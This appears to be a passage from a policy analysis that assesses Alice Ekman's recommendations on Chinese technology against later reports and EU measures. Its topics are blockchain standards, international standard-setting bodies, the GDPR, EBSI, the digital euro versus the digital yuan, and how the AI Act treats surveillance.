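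The brief itself shows how unclear the meaning of "blockchain" is. Ekman presents the digital yuan as a financial application of blockchain, whereas Artho and Creemers write that it does not use the technology. A settled definition would have prevented this disagreement but done little to address the underlying worry, because China's central bank can monitor payments with or without blockchain.

Artho and Creemers make the more practical proposal that the EU and other countries agree on benchmarks for a trusted blockchain system. These could specify who may delete records, who can switch the system off and who knows the users' names. A ministry buying a land registry could put those questions to every bidder, whatever the bidder calls the product. Benchmarks would bring most of the benefits that Ekman expects from a definition, without an argument over a word that ISO has already defined.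 Refusing to call the BSN a blockchain would also matter little to an African government that chose it because it was cheap.

### Who writes the standards

Ekman's second recommendation is that the EU strengthen its position as a standard-setter for blockchain, "especially through active participation in supranational and industry bodies". She notes that the European Commission was already active in the field, but that the landscape was complex and fragmented and China was promoting its own standards. Ekman does not say which bodies matter most, who should attend the meetings or who should pay for them.

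Those details matter because the EU has no vote in ISO or the ITU. It has to work through national standards institutes, governments and companies, which have their own priorities and often compete with one another. Two later sets of proposals deal with this more fully.

ECFR's *The tech standards that shape the future*, the calmer of the two, attributes China's growing influence mainly to its technological rise and finds that China has largely followed the rules. Exceptions include coordinated voting to push through Chinese standards and attempts to redesign internet protocols to suit state control. But most companies adopt a standard only if it is useful to them, which limits the spread of standards that serve a government's political aims. ECFR therefore advises the EU not to oppose Chinese participation as such, because that could split the international system into rival ones.

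ECFR recommends constant monitoring of standards bodies. There are several hundred of them, and ISO alone has more than 250 technical committees, so no ministry can follow them all. ECFR proposes a permanent platform that would automatically collect public data on new working groups, leadership changes and important proposals. Engineers, companies, civil society and policy experts would help interpret the results. The platform would concentrate on the standards that most affect the economy, security and values.

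The second set comes from a July 2025 report for the China Knowledge Network (CKN), a Dutch network that connects officials with researchers on China. Clingendael's *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025), named after the institute in The Hague that led the work, describes standards as a "strategic battleground" and Europe as largely reactive. The plan itself, in Clingendael's *Blueprint for action*, has five parts:

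- **Programming:** make standards part of industrial policy, and use public procurement and funding to bring companies along.
- **Promoting:** appoint national envoys for standards, and concentrate on technologies in which Europe has a good position.
- **Protecting:** limit transfers of sensitive technology, and build a monitoring platform much like ECFR's.
- **Partnering:** agree on priorities informally before votes, and work with countries such as Japan, South Korea and India.
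- **Process:** pay for people to join the work early, open up committee documents and assess the effects of standards on human rights.

Standards work is a full-time job in China, but Dutch committee members do it on the side and often have time only to attend meetings and vote. That leaves little time for drafting, where they could have the most influence. Companies usually pay for their experts' time and travel, and an ISO meeting can last three or four days, so small firms tend to stay away. By the time a European government notices a subject, the text may be at the voting stage and very hard to change. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice* describes how China, by contrast, arrives with complete technical proposals and seeks to lead committees, all of which the rules formally allow.

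Clingendael recommends funding teams for the preparatory phase, when committees settle the scope and definitions of later standards. This phase also connects Ekman's two recommendations. An EU definition of blockchain will have little effect on what companies build if it stays in a Brussels policy paper, but it could matter a great deal if European experts got it into the first draft of an international standard.

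China leads the ISO project on blockchain as a service, and Germany, Ireland and Portugal are among the countries that will send experts. The standard will include rules on privacy and access to data, both of which concern Ekman. But one of the project's stated aims is to make it easier to move between platforms, which would help European buyers. Europe would do better to send people with time to read the privacy clauses and propose alternatives than to oppose the project because it is Chinese. It should send them soon, since an ISO standard can take up to three years and the early drafts matter most.

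ECFR lists coordinated voting among China's worrying practices, yet Clingendael wants Europeans to align their positions before a vote. Clingendael adds that this should be transparent and respect the openness of the process, but a Chinese delegate might reasonably see no difference. Europe's approach would be easier to defend if it coordinated on drafting, where a good text can win support from countries outside the bloc.

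Both proposals also raise the question of whether blockchain deserves the effort. Clingendael suggests the Netherlands start by examining no more than five international committees. Artho and Creemers doubt that blockchain will transform the economy, and by ECFR's criteria it would have to compete with AI, 5G and batteries for the same few experts. Ekman's general advice to take part in standards bodies is sound, but a government with a limited budget might reasonably begin with another technology.

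The EU has moved in the direction Ekman recommended, though nothing indicates that the brief was the reason. It adopted a standardisation strategy in 2022, and a High-Level Forum to guide the work began in 2023. The forum has 55 members, including governments, standards bodies, companies and civil society groups, and has produced several papers. It is supposed to meet twice a year, but Clingendael found that it did not meet in 2024. ECFR criticises the forum for looking mainly inward and lacking foreign-policy expertise. The Dutch report concluded in July 2025 that the strategy still lacked "key implementation steps", according to CKN's summary.

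## What Europe's own digital rules and public systems can do

The EU decides what companies may sell in its own market, though it has no vote in ISO. Ekman observed in the 2019 study that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, was already shaping Europe's smart cities and would require foreign suppliers to adjust their products.

### Data protection as a market filter

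The GDPR applies to personal data regardless of who made the equipment that collects it. A city must have a lawful purpose for collecting the data, collect only what that purpose requires, and assess the risks before monitoring a public place on a large scale. Stricter rules apply to data that identify people by their faces, and transfers to countries such as China need legal safeguards. A supplier whose cameras count pedestrians in Wuhan might store every face on a central server. To sell the same product in Lyon, it would probably have to blur the faces inside the camera and delete the footage after a fixed period.

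Some of the products Ekman describes would need a lot of this work. In 2019 anyone on the internet could access a database from one Chinese smart-city system. It recorded whether each passer-by was smiling, had a beard or wore sunglasses, and labelled faces as Han Chinese or Uyghur. A reader could work out where people had gone, when and for how long. Another company's system used facial recognition to let residents through security gates, and shared the photographs with the police.

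The filter has a gap for safe-city technology because the GDPR does not cover police work. A separate EU directive covers that, and each country writes it into national law. France, Ekman's example of a strict country, loosened its rules in 2023 to let security services test software that detects abandoned bags and crowd surges, though still without facial recognition.

Ekman also cautioned that other regions, such as Central Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, were unlikely to take a similar path. In the 2020 article, Ekman added that Chinese companies losing sales elsewhere could gain them in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, where the debate about data protection and surveillance was quite different.

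Ekman's forecast has held up poorly for legislation. Kenya passed a law modelled on the GDPR in November 2019, a month before the study came out, and Nigeria passed a data-protection act in 2023. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that governments elsewhere also modelled their rules on Europe's. Even China adopted a personal-data law in 2021 that borrows from the GDPR. But Kenya's law makes an exception for national security, and China's gives state bodies wide discretion. The forecast holds up better for surveillance, because a government that wants to watch its citizens can pass a modern privacy law and exempt its interior ministry.

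European rules spread most easily when a company finds it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world, as with a phone charger. Surveillance software is different, because the supplier can switch facial recognition off for Lyon and on for Tashkent at almost no cost. European rules therefore change only what the supplier sells in Europe. They don't help European competitors abroad either, since a buyer there may see privacy protection as an extra cost, or as removing the function it wanted.

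Countries that hope to join the EU are a partial exception. Serbia has a data-protection law modelled on the GDPR, but Belgrade's camera network has kept growing.

### Ekman's advice to build

In the 2021 brief, Ekman wanted Europe to build products as well as filter them. The main candidate was the EU's public blockchain, the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI), meant for cross-border public services. In 2018, 21 member states and Norway agreed to cooperate on it, and it was due to start operating in 2021. Ekman called it a first step that needed to become more ambitious and comprehensive. She thought the EU was concentrating on private and financial uses of blockchain, while China was also testing it in government, in areas such as food safety and road management.

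Employers can use EBSI to verify diplomas from other countries. For example, a Portuguese university gives a graduate a digital diploma with its electronic signature. The blockchain holds a list of the institutions entitled to issue diplomas and the keys for checking their signatures, while the diploma itself stays with the graduate. An employer in Finland can then verify the diploma without calling the university. Keeping personal data off the blockchain also avoids a conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure.

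In 2024 a group of member states, well short of all 27, set up a consortium called Europeum to take over EBSI as its permanent operator. But the usefulness of a service for checking diplomas across borders depends on how many countries take part. An ordinary shared database could also do much of this checking. The blockchain's advantage is that no single government keeps the records, which matters less among countries that already trust one another's universities.

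Ekman also advised the EU to make blockchain a full part of its connectivity policy, which covers transport, energy and digital links and has been called Global Gateway since December 2021. She argued that blockchain could help systems in different European cities and regions work together, and could connect the EU with foreign partners "sharing similar approaches". That condition narrows the offer considerably, because the buyers Europe would have to win over, such as a Kenyan ministry that chose Huawei for its price, do not obviously share its approach.

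### The digital euro and the digital yuan

A digital euro would be electronic money issued by the European Central Bank (ECB) for use alongside cash. The ECB had not yet committed to introducing it when Ekman wrote. She advised that if the ECB went ahead, implementation should be "fast-paced" and the currency should suit a democracy, for instance by keeping the same level of anonymity as cash.

The digital yuan, by contrast, would let China's central bank view transactions itself, without having to ask companies such as Alipay and WeChat Pay, which together handled 90% of the country's digital payments. The banks and payment companies that were to distribute the currency already required users' real names and identity card numbers. Ekman thought Beijing might also use it to monitor dissidents abroad. The central bank calls its design "controllable anonymity" and lets people open small wallets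 with only a phone number. But Chinese phone companies register every number to a named person, so the anonymity mostly hides customers' identities from shops.

If someone buys a €12 book from a market stall with offline digital euros, the money passes from one phone to the other, and only the buyer and the stallholder know the details, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026). The buyer's bank sees that money went onto the phone, much as it sees a cash withdrawal. If the buyer orders the book online instead, the bank sees the payment, as it does with a card today, but under the draft law the ECB should not be able to tell who made it. Offline payments therefore come close to meeting Ekman's standard, while online payments fall short because banks have to check for money laundering.

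Europe has fallen well short on speed in developing the digital euro. Ekman reported in 2021 that a launch was perhaps five years away. The current plan is to be ready for a first issue in 2029, and even that depends on a law being in place in 2026, according to Banco de España's *Eurosystem moving to next phase of digital euro project*. The European Parliament gave its backing in June. In November, ECB board member Piero Cipollone urged lawmakers to finish by the end of the year, as EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reports. Negotiations were still under way in early December. Much of the delay was political, since the Commission had proposed the law in June 2023.

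The technical work is further along. The ECB has scheduled a pilot for the second half of 2027, according to its *Digital euro progress report* (2026). Staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks will use a test version, which is not legal tender, to pay in shops, online and by phone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). In July, the ECB chose 36 payment companies to take part (ECB, 2026). It has also signed agreements with European standards organisations to use existing open standards, which should make it harder for any one supplier to lock shops in.

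Whether the delay did any harm is debatable. Matsui (2025) suggests in *Europe could win the battle for the future of digital money* that speed is probably not the top priority with something as important as money. For example, the ECB intends to cap each person's holding of digital euros at around €3,000 so that savers do not withdraw too much money from banks. Matsui concedes that too much caution could also hobble the project.

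Ekman's first-mover argument is weak for payments inside Europe, since people there will not adopt the yuan just because China digitised it first. It is stronger for cross-border payments, where China had a second scheme besides the universal payment network. In February 2021 China co-founded a project with the central banks of Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority to test international payments in digital currencies. Ekman was still cautious about the yuan's prospects. It made up about 2% of the world's foreign exchange reserves, compared with nearly 60% for the dollar, and China's capital controls limit its international use whatever the technology.

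According to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026), the project now aims to make the euro zone less reliant on American credit cards as relations with Washington fray. Europe is therefore following Ekman's advice here largely because of its dependence on the United States, rather than the dependence on China that she was writing about.

### The AI Act and the safe city

Ekman does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Her comments on Chinese AI in the smart-city study mainly concern video surveillance. China had an estimated 200 million cameras by mid-2018, four times as many as the United States. She noted that video surveillance is "largely useless" without AI and the cross-analysis of data.

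The Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans some uses and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. Several of the practices in Ekman's study would run into one or the other:

| Practice in Chinese cities | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Live cameras compare passers-by with a police watchlist | Banned for police in public places, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes |
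| Software labels faces as Han Chinese or Uyghur | The Act bans sorting individuals by race from their biometric data, with an exemption for some police labelling of lawfully acquired images |
| A screen at a crossing shows jaywalkers' faces, names and ID numbers | Jaywalking is not a listed crime, so police could not use live facial recognition for it |
| Police search recorded footage for a face | High-risk but legal, with conditions that include authorisation for targeted searches |

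A country must pass its own law before its police can run even the permitted live searches, and the police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. A European city could legally own much of the same equipment as a Chinese one, so the difference lies mostly in whether a court or independent authority can refuse a search. Residents' protection would depend on judges refusing requests that go too far.

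The Act applies equally to American, Chinese and European suppliers, and leaves high-risk suppliers to other laws. It also doesn't stop a European company from exporting a system that it could not sell at home, which is awkward because the Union warns other governments about Chinese surveillance.

For high-risk systems, the Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on harmonised European standards for the detail. Products that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, then publishes references to the ones it accepts. A company selling facial recognition can generally assess its own product if it follows the standards in full, but otherwise needs an outside assessor. Much of what the law means in practice therefore depends on the standards. The Act calls for an appropriate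 level of accuracy, for example, but the standards have to specify how to test a camera at night, on faces of every skin colour.

The standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025, are late, and the delay has affected the law's timetable. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though the Commission has only been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Most high-risk rules were also originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and August 2028 for AI inside products like machinery.

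### Whether to share AI standards with China

John Seaman argues in *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, an Ifri policy brief from October 2024, that Europe and China need some common standards despite their rivalry. Without them, cooperation on AI safety would lack a technical basis and the two sides could decouple further. Seaman wants international work to go through established bodies such as ISO, with clear limits on foreign participation in each side's domestic standards and stronger rules against malign influence. He also wants Europe to prioritize closer work with partners, notably the United States.

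This is feasible because people can agree on a measurement without agreeing on what to do with it. European and Chinese engineers could agree on how to calculate the rate at which a camera mistakes one person for another, even if they disagree about whether police may point the camera at a demonstration. European buyers could then compare suppliers on the same test. The danger is that a choice about values slips into a technical text, for instance if a standard data format for faces includes a field for ethnicity.

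Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research, extends the case for cooperating with China to AI regulation in the ISDP interview *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). Gómez-Hernández and García García are more doubtful in *Anti-scale regulations* (2026), where they say they think a rapprochement on AI is a long way off and that a bilateral disagreement has become a contest over forums and coalitions.

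China's own strategy may also reduce what Europe can achieve through ISO. Mattlin, Sinkkonen and Zhu find in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that rivalry with the United States has restricted China's options in formal international standardisation. Beijing has promoted standards that develop from companies' open-source products, and has focused more of its multilateral work on the Global South. For example, a developer in Nairobi who builds on a free Chinese model adopts its formats immediately, perhaps years before a committee votes on an alternative.

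*EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports a more sweeping challenge from a Chinese academic, who argues that middle powers will rely on American or Chinese technology and urges Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to them. The comments came days after the EU presented a package of measures for technological sovereignty, which it defines as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies. Europeans share part of the academic's assessment. Participants at an EUISS roundtable in June 2026 discussed Europe's overdependence on American providers and the risk that EU regulation and slow decisions would leave it further behind. Ekman was not among the named speakers.

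Two European analyses caution against simply cutting rules in response. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a setter of norms, and recommends more investment and European digital infrastructure, as well as rules for AI with both civilian and military uses. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes that EU policymakers meant the AI Act to be a model for the world, and argues that it can have that influence only if it is good regulation.

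European law remains useful even when Europe depends on foreign suppliers. A ban on live facial recognition binds the police in Lyon whether their software comes from California, Shenzhen or Paris. But the law is harder to enforce once a product has become difficult to replace. A regulator can readily order a supplier out of the market when three others offer the same service, but will hesitate if hospitals and tax offices would stop working the next day.
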